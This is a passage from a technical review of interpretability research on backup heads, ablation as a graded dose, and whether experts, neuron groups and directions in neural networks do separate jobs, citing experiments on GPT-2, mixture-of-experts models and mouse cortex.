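The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the intact network's probabilities and averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities, so it counts as no change. The method subtracts a head's effect in one condition from its effect in the other because a head whose removal does equally large damage in both is important but isn't a backup. When effects are measured on the logits, the change in a head's effect equals the sum of all its interaction terms with the primary heads. The method obtains this sum in 284 evaluations of the prompt set, without measuring each term separately.

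With zero ablation, the ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight documented backups, where 0.5 is chance. Ranking heads only by the damage from ablating them after the primaries were ablated scored 0.758. The method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under four replacement rules, so it was less sensitive to the replacement value than the single-ablation ranking was.

As a control, the researchers tested whether removing any three heads would reveal the same backups. From 5,000 random trios, they chose the 16 that best matched the name-movers in damage caused, size of the change in the output, and depth in the network. Removing these trios gave an average score of about 0.40, which is worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads, not to any disturbance of similar size.

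Freezing heads at their intact outputs after removing the primaries tested whether their response to the removal mattered to performance. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the method's own top eight heads lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, though the random result varied widely. Freezing heads selected because they tended to be active along with the primaries lowered it by 1.97. A large loss shows that some response was helping, but it doesn't show that the frozen heads specifically replace the lost function.

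The method also requires the researcher to know the primary heads already. Only four of the eight heads it ranked highest were documented backups, though some of the others may be backups that earlier work missed. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. The method's scores correlated positively with the repair measured by freezing in 11 of 12 tests covering four kinds of heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

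### Fading the primary heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* also scaled the three primary heads down gradually, removing a fraction s of their output. This fraction differs from the mixing weight α because most of the network's other heads stay at full strength. On the summed path with zero replacement, however, every silenced unit has s = α, so the experiment shows what happens to later units as a sweep fades earlier ones.

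| s | Backup output size | Extra loss from ablating a backup | Random head output size | Extra loss from ablating a random head | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.047 | 1.000 | −0.004 | 2.583 |
| 0.25 | 1.038 | 0.062 | 1.002 | −0.009 | 2.502 |
| 0.5 | 1.077 | 0.076 | 1.003 | −0.014 | 2.441 |
| 0.75 | 1.114 | 0.090 | 1.005 | −0.019 | 2.398 |
| 1 | 1.150 | 0.104 | 1.006 | −0.023 | 2.357 |

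Output size is the length, or norm, of a head's output vector relative to its length in the intact network. The backup heads' outputs grew by 15%, and the damage from ablating a backup head more than doubled. The outputs of random heads hardly changed in size, and ablating these heads became very slightly more helpful.

Backup output rises by 0.036 to 0.039 from each row to the next, and the extra loss rises by 0.014 or 0.015. The backups therefore respond from the start of the fading, not only once the primaries have nearly failed. They also mattered a little before any fading, since ablating one in the intact network raised the loss by 0.047.

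### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair requires no unit to take on a new role. In their account, later units already respond to earlier ones by a fixed amount in the intact network, and ablation reveals this coupling by changing the signal the later units receive.

They test the idea on true-or-false questions. Each factual statement has a partner that differs only in the claim it makes, so that one is true and the other false. Suppose a neuron's activation is a(x) on one statement and a(x′) on its partner. Their midpoint is m = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and their difference is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Fixing the neuron at some value v gives a dose of

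λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron at its normal value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value from the opposite statement.

Suppose the neuron outputs 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, m is 2 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −2. This replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" twice as strong as the neuron's normal one. On the false statement, setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of +2, which doubles the correct signal. If the two activations were instead 3 and 2.8, zero ablation on the true statement would give a dose of −29. The same ablation rule can therefore produce very different interventions across prompts.

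To measure how a later unit r responds, Ahmad and colleagues first set the dose of the early neuron. They then replace r's activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, where they give the early neuron the mirror-image setting. The resulting fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts is r's contribution. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line,

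contribution of r = own + γλ,

for doses between −1 and 1. Here "own" is r's contribution when the early neuron carries no signal, and γ is the strength of the coupling. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which contributes less as the early signal fades. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, which contributes more.

A counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the intact network, 1 when the early signal is removed and 4 when it is reversed. In a deletion experiment, this unit would appear to switch from opposing the right answer to supporting it, even though its response rule had not changed.

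Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each, they found one or two early neurons that accounted for 53% to 57% of the logit difference between the verdicts. Of the 81 later units these neurons could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The units were mostly individual neurons or directions in a head's output. The researchers chose them because their weights promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not apply to other units.

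They fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the unit's full range of response. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. Beyond a dose of −1 the responses levelled off, so the straight-line rule holds only within the range of natural activations.

The weights gave some independent evidence. The more closely an early neuron's output direction matched the directions a later unit reads, the steeper the later unit's slope tended to be, with a pooled rank correlation of 0.73. However, this measure doesn't predict whether a unit is a relay or a counterweight, and it correlates with the unit's contribution in the intact network about as well as with the slope.

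In GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads the intervention could affect followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. This supports a steady coupling but doesn't rule out that these heads are backups. The definition of a counterweight depends only on the slope, so any backup whose contribution rises steadily as the primary signal fades also meets it.

The main experiments use one task and one answer position, so they don't show whether longer answers involve similar couplings. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their test shows a smooth response but can't rule out other smooth curves.

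### Switches and steady couplings

The two studies largely agree that later heads in GPT-2 small contribute more as the name-mover heads are ablated. They disagree about whether the ablation activates backup heads that were inactive or changes the input to heads that were already responding.

The almost equal steps in the fading experiment favour steady coupling but don't prove it, because they are averages over eight backup heads. The average would also rise in equal steps if two of the eight switched on abruptly in each quarter of the fade. Averaging over prompts could hide abrupt switches in the same way. The curves for individual heads on individual prompts would show whether each response is gradual.

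A straight line doesn't rule out dormancy either. In the formula q + (1 − q) × b, fading the primary unit means setting q to 1 − s. Ablating the backup then has an effect of s, which is zero in the intact network and rises linearly as the primary unit fades. The backup is therefore fully dormant at the start, even though it has no threshold. To tell whether a unit was already active, we need its effect at s = 0, because the shape of the curve only shows whether the unit switches on at a threshold. The GPT-2 backups already had a small effect in the intact network, so they were at most partly dormant.

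Raising the primary heads to 125% of their normal strength would test whether the backups are steadily coupled to them or respond only to a failure. If they are steadily coupled, the backups should contribute less. Extending the trend in the table, their output size would fall to about 0.96 and the extra loss from ablating one to about 0.03. If the backups respond only to a failure, neither number should change.

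Another test needs no ablation, because the name-movers' output varies naturally between ordinary prompts. If the coupling is steady, the backups should contribute more when the name-movers contribute less, at about the rate the fading experiment predicts. A switch that responds only to values outside the natural range would not produce this pattern. The prompts would need to be closely matched, because a difficult sentence could affect both groups at once.

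Freezing the backups can't distinguish between the two accounts, because it blocks their response whether they are switching on or following a fixed line. Both accounts therefore predict a loss. Changes in normalization need a separate control. With the normalization scale held at its values from the intact network, the backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation* kept about 81% of their growth. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling. Later layers amplifying a weaker signal can't be the main explanation for either result.

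### Brief silencing in mouse motor cortex

Neuroscientists can also silence part of a brain briefly and watch what happens when it starts working again. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mouse experiment to show how this can reveal the relationship between two parts. The experiment comes from *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016).

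The mice had to wait before making a movement. During the delay, neurons on both sides of a region at the front of the brain fired in a pattern that predicted the movement. The plan might have been stored separately on each side, stored on both sides with each able to restore the other, or maintained only by the two sides working together.

These possibilities predict different results after one side is briefly silenced. If the sides store the plan separately and can't exchange it, the silenced side should lose its copy permanently. If each side depends on the other to hold the plan, silencing one should make both lose it. If they are redundant and connected, the working side should restore the plan to the other.

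When the experimenters silenced one side, activity there quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, activity did not recover by the end of the delay. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two sides are partly redundant modules, each able to hold the plan and to restore it in the other. Permanently removing one side could have shown that the mouse managed without it, but not that the other side could restore its activity.

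An experimenter could run a similar test on a language model by silencing a head for a few words of the input, switching it back on and checking whether its output on later words returns to normal. The experimenter would then repeat the test with the head's suspected backup also silenced over the same words. If the head recovers only when the backup has kept working, the backup is probably preserving information that the head needs.

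Brief silencing can also exaggerate a region's importance. Hu and colleagues describe work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing a brain region disrupted singing at once, while permanently destroying the region disrupted it only temporarily. Sudden silencing disturbs the regions that receive signals from the silenced one, whereas after permanent damage the rest of the brain has time to adjust. Ablating a trained network is closer to sudden silencing, because the weights stay fixed and the other units can't adjust to the loss.

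In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks* (2021), Chen, Kang and colleagues recorded from both sides of the frontal cortex and found that its organization varied from mouse to mouse. Separately trained copies of a neural network could differ in the same way, so researchers need to check whether a backup found in one copy also exists in others.

### Reading the middle of the sweep

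A redundant unit, a steadily coupled unit and a switch can have identical endpoints in a sweep. In the earlier example with units A and B, we now fade A while B can change in response. The redundant B always outputs 1. The coupled B outputs 1 minus A's output. The switch B outputs 0 until A falls below half strength, then 1. The table gives B's output in each case and, for the switch, the network's score (the sum of the two outputs).

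| Fraction of A removed | Redundant B | Coupled B | Switching B | Score with switching B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score is 1 at both ends of the sweep in all three cases. It stays at 1 throughout for the redundant and coupled units, so the experimenter can identify only the switch from the score alone. To tell the other two apart, the experimenter has to record B's output or repeat the sweep with B frozen. With B frozen, the score stays at 1 for the redundant unit and falls steadily to 0 for the coupled one.

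In an α sweep, the experimenter runs each value twice, once with later units free to respond and once with them frozen at their intact outputs. The gap between the two curves measures the effect of their response, and is zero at α = 0 by construction. A gap that grows steadily from α = 0 suggests coupling, while a sudden jump suggests a switch, provided that it appears on individual prompts and not only in the average. When the ensemble covers several layers, the experimenter should also record the isolated unit's own output at each α, to see how far it has moved from its role in the ensemble.

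The dose formula complicates comparing prompts. For the neuron that outputs 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, fading its output to zero gives a dose of 1 − 3α on the true statement. The signal disappears at α = 1/3 and is fully reversed at α = 2/3, so the last third of the sweep is outside the natural range. For the neuron with activations of 3 and 2.8, the dose is 1 − 30α, and the signal disappears at α = 1/30. If later units respond linearly and then level off, they will level off at different values of α on different prompts, and averaging over prompts will bend the curve.

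Replacing the neuron's output with the midpoint of its two activations avoids this. The dose is 1 − α on every prompt, so the sweep starts from the normal signal, ends with no signal and never reverses it. The method needs a matched partner for each prompt and a single number to adjust. The output of a whole attention head is a vector, so the researcher would first have to choose which direction in it to fade.

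## Whether experts in mixture-of-experts models do separate jobs

Every attention head in a layer runs on every token, but most experts in a mixture-of-experts model don't run on a given token. If the router sends Arabic text to some experts and code to others, those experts seem like good candidates for having separate functions. Ablation experiments have confirmed few such cases in ordinary mixture-of-experts models. Researchers have had more success with models trained to be modular.

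### How a router chooses experts

For each token, the router turns its scores for the experts into shares p₁, p₂ and so on, and the layer runs only the k experts with the largest shares:

layer output = the sum over the chosen experts of pᵢ × Eᵢ(x) + the outputs of any shared experts.

Here x is the token's current representation and Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i. Shared experts, which only some models have, run on every token. Some models rescale the chosen experts' shares to add up to one.

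How often an expert runs depends partly on a training penalty unrelated to its function, so an expert may run often because of the penalty. The penalty discourages the router from sending most tokens to a few experts. A common version is n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ), where n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one chosen per token, the penalty is 1 if the router uses all four equally and 4 if it always assigns one expert a probability of 1.

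Chernov (2025), in *Evaluating Expert Contributions in a MoE LLM for Quiz-Based Tasks*, recorded which experts the router chose while OLMoE answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Seven of the 64 experts in the first layer ran on more than 95% of the questions, and Chernov saw no significant difference between subjects. The recordings cover only the point where the model gives its answer, so these experts may be responding to the question format.

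Chernov also calculated an accuracy for each expert, which is the whole model's accuracy on the questions where that expert ran. Experts that ran on every question therefore all have the same accuracy, 52.52%. In the last layer, the accuracies ranged from 45% to 80%, but a high value may only mean that the router used the expert on easy questions.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, checked whether such statistics predict the damage from ablation. They tested OLMoE and two other language models, using four statistics: how often an expert runs, its average share when it does, and the size and variability of its activations. For each statistic, they took 200 tokens in each of five layers per model and compared the damage from ablating the highest-ranked active expert with the damage from ablating the lowest-ranked one. None of the 60 comparisons met their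 standard for significance, though samples of this size could have missed weak effects. The same procedure detected an effect in OLMoE's last layer when they ranked experts by their share for the specific token.

In OLMoE, Engmann and colleagues also removed up to seven of a layer's eight active experts, one after another, starting with the expert that had the largest share. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average, which increases perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by less than about 9%. In the last layer, removing two raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, or about 54% in perplexity. Removing seven nearly isolates one expert per token, but they never removed all eight, so, as with the BERT layers cut to one head, there is no baseline for measuring an isolation effect.

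A single expert can still have a large effect on particular predictions. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, a 2026 paper on a new kind of router, silencing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9% after a prompt about a patient's serious diagnosis. One prompt can't show whether silencing the expert would leave other predictions intact.

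*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that the single expert is a valid unit of analysis. The experimenters gave OLMoE's experts descriptive labels, then wrote prompts that should activate each expert and make it promote a particular word. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the target word or among the top eight. The top-eight result is weak evidence, since only eight experts run per token and any active expert that helps at all will be in the top eight. On prompts written for other experts, the expert was idle in 80% of cases, but this alone doesn't show specialization, since an expert picked at random would be idle for 87.5% of tokens. Better evidence is that the router consistently selected the expert on prompts written for it but usually not on the others. These results show when the expert runs and what it adds, but not what the model loses without it.

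### Six families in Command A+

In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested groups of experts in Command A+, an open-weights language model with 218 billion parameters. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, eight of which run per token. The researchers pre-registered the test, meaning they fixed the groups and their supposed jobs before ablating anything.

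They first ran labelled text through the model and recorded how much routing weight each expert received. For each type of text (maths, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish), they then grouped the 16 experts with the highest lift into a family. Lift compares an expert's use on that type of text with its use overall.

To ablate a family, they set its experts' scores to minus infinity in every layer before the router chose. The router then picked eight experts from outside the family and rescaled their shares. This is gentler than setting the experts' outputs to zero, because substitutes run in their place. Ablating a family this way therefore does lasting damage only if the substitutes can't do its job.

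A family counted as modular if it met two conditions. First, the harm to its own job had to exceed the average harm from about ten random sets of 16 experts by more than two standard deviations. Second, the worst harm to any other job had to be at most a third of the harm to its own. Salomone and colleagues applied these conditions first to the measured effects and then, more strictly, to the unfavourable ends of their 95% confidence intervals.

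They measured harm by the share of tasks the model solved and by the likelihood it gave to the text of a problem, to the correct solution, and to ordinary text in each language. For languages, they used a standard set of translated passages and separate Wikipedia articles. The main results are increases in loss, measured on the Wikipedia articles for languages.

| Family | Harm to own job (95% interval) | Random sets, mean + 2 SD | Worst harm to another job | Measured effects | Intervals |
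|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 (1.73–1.86) | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 (1.23–1.36) | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 (0.59–0.67) | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Maths | 0.37 (0.33–0.41) | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
| Code | 0.49 (0.39–0.61) | 0.08 | 0.17 (maths) | Fail | Fail |
| General | 0.10 (0.05–0.16) | 0.19 | not given | Fail | Fail |

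Only the Arabic family passed both versions of the test. Masking it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. The comparison covers other languages but not maths or code, so it shows only that the family is selective among languages.

The general-reasoning family did no more damage to its own task than random experts did, and the Chinese family did more than half as much harm to English as to Chinese. The Spanish family looked selective on the translated passages, but on Wikipedia text it also harmed Arabic, and it passed the test on measured effects by only 0.002. The main test used a compressed version of the model. At full precision, the Spanish family failed by 0.015, while the Arabic result hardly changed.

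Whether the maths family appeared selective depended on the measure. When Salomone and colleagues counted solved problems, masking the family lowered accuracy by 16 points on maths and 11 points on a general reasoning test, so it was far from selective. Masking affected general reasoning much less when they measured the likelihood of the correct solution instead, and the family passed the selectivity test on the measured effects. They suggest that maths and general questions share reasoning experts, which the model uses heavily when it has to solve a problem but much less when it only scores a short answer.

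The results for code were split differently. Masking the code family of experts had no effect on the number of programming tasks solved, but it raised the loss by 1.29 on the text of programming problems and by 0.62 on maths problems. A researcher who measured only tasks solved would conclude that these experts did nothing for code, while one who measured only loss would conclude that they mattered a great deal, but not only for code.

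The accuracy tests were small. The 16-point drop in maths is four problems out of 25, and the programming test had 60 tasks, so the zero result for code doesn't rule out a real effect. The loss measurements used 80 to 150 items per job. Each test ran with a single random seed.

The rule may also have been too strict, because it compares a family's harm with that of the random sets only on the family's own job, not on other jobs. Masking the Spanish family raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43, which is within the 0.64 band for random sets of experts on Arabic. The "bleed" into Arabic that counted against the Spanish family may therefore be the usual effect of masking any 16 experts. Subtracting the average random-set damage from both figures before taking the ratio would test this.

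The way the families were formed may also have hidden some specialization. Salomone and colleagues mask a family in every layer, and they don't name a layer when they report that the Arabic and Spanish families share experts 30 and 86. A family therefore seems to consist of the same 16 expert numbers throughout the network. But expert 30 in one layer and expert 30 in the next have separate weights, and nothing makes them do the same job. Choosing 16 experts separately in each layer might produce more selective families.

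As a positive control, Salomone and colleagues mapped the routing of a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which earlier researchers had found separate experts for languages and tasks. They found the same pattern, with an average overlap of 0.60 between the top experts for two languages and 0.19 between those for a language and a task. For Command A+, the figures were 0.49 and 0.40. Finding the known pattern in Qwen3 supports their method of identifying families, but it doesn't show whether masking those families would do selective damage. They ran no negative control, and their conclusion covers only Command A+.

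They suggest that Arabic stands out because its script and vocabulary make it easy for a router to separate. If so, the family may process the script more than the language. Persian uses a form of the Arabic script, so testing the family on Persian and on Arabic written in Latin letters would help distinguish the effect of the script from that of the language.

### Training a model to work with fewer experts

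In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI and UC Berkeley, trained a model whose experts form groups that can work without the rest. Their method relies on the fact that the words in one document usually concern the same topic.

1. Average the router's shares over all the document's tokens.
2. Keep the d experts with the highest averages as the document's pool.
3. Set all other experts' shares to zero and rescale the rest.
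4. Let each token choose its experts from the pool.

Documents on similar topics tend to get similar pools, so groups of experts can develop around topics without anyone labelling the documents. Wang and colleagues chose the pool size at random for each document, from 8 up to all 127 routed experts. In smaller trial runs, a model that always trained with pools of 32 scored lower on MMLU when it used all its experts (33.6%) than when it used 32 (36.6%). Varying the pool size removed this problem.

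Wang and colleagues compared EMO with a standard model of the same design, with 128 experts per layer, one of them shared. Both were trained on a trillion tokens and scored similarly with all their experts available. For each subject area, the researchers used a few examples to find the experts with the highest average shares, and deleted the others. EMO's scores fell by about 1 percentage point when it kept 25% of its experts and by about 3 points when it kept 12.5%. On MMLU, its accuracy fell from 42.8% with all experts to 41.4% with 25% and 39.9% with 12.5%.

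The standard model lost about 10 and 15 points. The larger loss would leave it near 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent* reports that, with half its experts, the standard model's score on grade-school maths problems fell from 13.9% to 4.9%, while EMO's fell from 12.0% to 11.0%.

Small random subsets of EMO's experts performed about as well as guessing, so the selected experts could do something that most groups of the same size couldn't. But Wang and colleagues tested each subset on the subject they had selected it for, so sixteen experts that were good at every subject would have done just as well.

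Two other results suggest that EMO's groups of experts differ by topic. The sets of experts its router used differed much more between topics than the standard model's did. Subsets of experts from an earlier version, trained on less data, also did relatively badly on MMLU's miscellaneous category, where smaller models trained from scratch beat them. A direct test would keep only the maths experts and measure performance on history, then remove the maths experts from the full model and measure performance on both subjects.

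### Lesions in two other modular designs

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided layers of a small image classifier into four modules of neurons. For each image, only the module with the strongest activation stayed on. An added training loss, which didn't use the images' labels, rewarded a clear winner on each image and balanced use of the modules over many images. The network's accuracy was within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's.

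They assigned each of 100 image classes to the module that its images selected most often. They then ablated each module and compared how much accuracy fell on its own classes with how much it fell on all the others. For comparison, they ran the same test on an ordinary network and on a "clustered" one, whose training concentrates connections within predefined groups of neurons.

| Network | Hidden layer | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap |
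|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Competition | 2 | 22.38 | 11.39 | 10.99 |
| Sparse Competition | 3 | 27.32 | 9.17 | 18.15 |
| Clustered | 2 | 37.40 | 15.50 | 21.90 |
| Clustered | 3 | 24.48 | 10.59 | 13.89 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 32.22 | 21.64 | 10.58 |
| Ordinary | 3 | 19.90 | 13.13 | 6.77 |

In layer 2, the gap in the Sparse Competition network is barely larger than in the ordinary one, whose "modules" are just blocks of neurons. Assigning each class to the block that responds to it most strongly is therefore enough to produce a gap nearly as large. The layer 3 result is better evidence of specialization.

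The one-third limit from the Command A+ test is also hard to meet here. Only one of the eight Sparse Competition modules meets it, even if we use the average harm to other classes instead of the worst. Six of the eight clustered modules do, but the clustered network divided the work very unevenly, with one module in layer 3 having 86 of the 100 classes. These lesion results come from one training run per network.

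*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) reports more selective lesions in dense language models, which have no router. The method splits each weight matrix into groups, such as the weights of one attention head, and gives each group a degree of membership in one shared module and six specialized modules, each for one domain such as code or law. During training, it compares the weight changes that would reduce the loss on each domain. Groups whose changes agree across domains move towards the shared module, and groups that matter mainly to one domain move towards that domain's module.

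To remove module m, they subtract its portion of every weight. If Δ(m, k) is the resulting increase in loss on domain k, their selective lesion score is

SLS(m, k) = Δ(m, k) − the average of Δ(m, q) over all other domains q.

Losses averaged 0.190 on a module's own domain and 0.006 on the others in a model with 160 million parameters, 0.156 and 0.011 in one with 8 billion, and 0.166 and 0.006 in one with 32 billion. Even if all the harm to the other five domains fell on one of them and none improved, that harm would be less than a fifth of the harm to the module's own domain in the smallest and largest models, and about a third in the 8-billion-parameter model.

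As a check, Meng and colleagues shuffled the assignments while removing the same total size of weights. The learned modules scored higher than the shuffled ones in both models they tested this way. But CORTEX uses the domain labels during training, so the separation doesn't show how language models organize themselves. In the two larger models, removing a module also raised perplexity on its domain by only about 17% or 18%, so the rest of the network could still do most of the task.

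### One expert for every token

Keeping a useful subset of experts is much less severe than isolating one. With 16 experts left in each layer, EMO's router can still choose a different combination for every token, and the shared expert and attention layers keep running. With only eight left, the router has to use all of them and can vary only their weights. EMO's MMLU accuracy fell to 36.1% with eight experts, still well above guessing.

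In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of active routed experts in DeepSeekMoE from six to one per token, and perplexity rose by only about 5%. They kept the expert with the largest share for each token, so different tokens used different experts, and two shared experts stayed active. The result suggests that the other five experts add little for most tokens, but not that any one expert can do the work of the whole layer.

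Chaudhari and colleagues also report a similarity of up to 0.95 between a layer's output with one expert and with six. Unlike the perplexity result, this figure is inflated because both outputs include the same incoming signal. For example, if that signal has length 10 and two experts add vectors of length 1 at right angles to it and to each other, the totals have a similarity of 0.99 even though the experts' outputs are unrelated.

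Sending every token through one fixed expert would be a harsher test. In a balanced model that runs 8 of 64 experts, each expert normally processes one token in eight, so the router would have sent seven eighths of the tokens elsewhere. The experimenter would also have to choose how much weight to give the expert's output. Chernov found that in OLMoE's last layer, the highest-weighted of the eight chosen experts gets on average 19% of their total weight, and the lowest gets 9%. Keeping an expert at its usual weight would make the layer's output much weaker, while giving it all the weight would amplify the expert's output roughly 5 to 11 times.

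Even choosing the best expert for each token may not be enough. In their statistical theory of these models, He and colleagues prove that one expert per input can suffice where a single specialist dominates each region of the input space. Where the best answer is a mixture of two experts, using only one leaves an error that remains however much data the router is trained on. For example, if the right answer is 1 and the two experts output 0 and 2, their average is exactly right, but either output alone is off by 1.

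Training strongly affects how well a model tolerates a change in the number of active experts. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), an image model trained with five experts per input did about as well as could be expected with three to seven, but much worse with one. The paper attributes the drop to the model never having had to rely on a single expert. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) found that going from two active experts to one also lowered performance, though merging experts' weights could make up the loss.

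The training schedule can matter as much as the final number of experts. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compares models that finished training with four experts per token. Cutting the number to two raised perplexity from 12.6 to 13.9 in a model that started training with two experts per token, and from 13.0 to 25.5 in a model that started with one expert. In *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), training with anywhere from six to ten experts gave better results than training with exactly eight, at every number of experts tested.

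The mismatch can also favor the single module. When Rossigneux and Haroun routed two layers, their network scored 59.4% with one module on per layer and 36.2% with all of them on. An α sweep on this network would start from the poorly performing ensemble and improve as it approached a single module, simply because the network was trained with one module on per layer.

A fairer way to isolate an expert is to test it only on tokens that the router normally sends to it, since a low score on tokens it has rarely processed is little evidence of its function. The experimenter would silence the layer's other routed experts and compare the result with silencing all the routed experts, including the one being tested. They would then repeat this on tokens from other tasks that also use the expert.

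### Separate functions or graceful pruning

A model prunes gracefully if its performance falls slowly as it loses experts. As with the translation model's dispensable heads, graceful pruning alone doesn't show whether the units have separate functions. The OLMoE and DeepSeekMoE results are evidence only of graceful pruning, since neither measures whether removing an expert harms one job more than others.

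EMO provides stronger evidence, because selected groups of experts preserve performance on a subject while random groups of the same size do not. This suggests that a selected group is nearly sufficient for its subject, but showing that the group's function is separable would also require tests on other subjects.

Removing the Arabic family or the CORTEX modules does selective damage, which supports the other half of the claim, but neither experiment shows that these units can do their jobs with the other specialized units silenced. Sparse Competition comes closest to testing both halves, since each image uses one module in a routed layer and ablating that module harms its own classes more than others. The separation is partial, and it applies to modules that training forced to work alone.

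## Whether neuron groups, directions and circuits do separate jobs

A network's designers define the boundaries of each expert. Most networks have no such boundaries below the level of heads and layers, so researchers have to decide what counts as a unit before they can test it. If the test finds no separate functions, the network may have none, or the researchers may have divided it in the wrong places.

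### Masks that select weights

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, let a training procedure choose the unit. Two jobs can use the same neuron without using any of the same weights, in which case the neuron is little more than a shared wire. They therefore searched for the weights that each job needs:

1. Train the network on all the jobs, then freeze its weights.
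2. Give every weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9.
3. Draw random masks that keep or delete each weight, and run the masked network on one job.
4. Adjust the probabilities to reduce the error on that job, with a penalty for keeping weights.
5. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half, and delete the rest.

A mask can only keep or delete a weight. If it could also rescale weights, training the mask might build a new function instead of finding one the network already had.

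Running the network with the mask isolates the selected weights. Inverting the mask removes them and keeps the rest, so one mask allows both tests. Csordás and colleagues tried this on networks that add two separate pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. The table shows accuracy for a feedforward network, which processes its input in one pass, and an LSTM, which processes it over several steps. Guessing would give 1% accuracy.

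| Weights kept | Feedforward, pair 1 | Feedforward, pair 2 | LSTM, pair 1 | LSTM, pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1's weights | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All except pair 1's | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |
| Pair 2's weights | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| All except pair 2's | 92% | 21% | 99% | 2% |

Each set of weights can do its job alone, and removing it leaves the other job largely intact. The two functions are separable by the usual criteria, yet both are addition. Csordás and colleagues count learning the same operation twice as a failure to reuse a module. A double dissociation can therefore separate two copies of one function that take different inputs.

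In another experiment, networks learned to add or multiply the same two numbers, depending on an instruction. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the layers between them. Across the experiments, sharing depended more on whether two jobs had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they used the same operation.

The measured overlap also depends on the formula. Intersection over union divides the number of shared weights by the number used by at least one of the two jobs, while intersection over minimum divides it by the number used by the job that needs fewer weights. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If addition used 100 weights and multiplication used those 100 plus 280 others, addition would have no weights of its own, but the intersection over union would be only 0.26, while the intersection over minimum would be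 1.

Choosing a mask is a kind of training, so it could produce a working subnetwork that the intact network never uses. Inverting the mask, which deletes the selected weights, is a partial check. If the intact network didn't depend on those weights, deleting them would do little harm, but in the addition experiment it reduced accuracy to between 2% and 21%.

### Functions that share every neuron

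Two jobs can also use the same neurons but different directions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of activity across neurons. Suppose job A needs a signal a and job B needs a signal b, and a network has two neurons with the outputs

n₁ = (a + b)/√2 and n₂ = (a − b)/√2.

Both neurons carry both signals. Later layers can recover a as (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b as (n₁ − n₂)/√2. Silencing the first neuron disrupts both jobs, because the recovered value of a becomes (a − b)/2 and that of b becomes (b − a)/2. An experimenter who ablates neurons would conclude that the jobs are inseparable.

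The experimenter could instead rotate the coordinates so that one axis measures a and the other b, set a to zero, and rotate back. The neurons would then output b/√2 and −b/√2. Job A would fail and job B would be unaffected, although both jobs use both neurons.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, distinguish three grades of modularity:

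- Unit-level modularity means that the jobs use different neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity means that some rotation puts the jobs in separate subspaces, or sets of directions.
- Linear modularity means that some invertible linear map does so, even if the subspaces are not at right angles.

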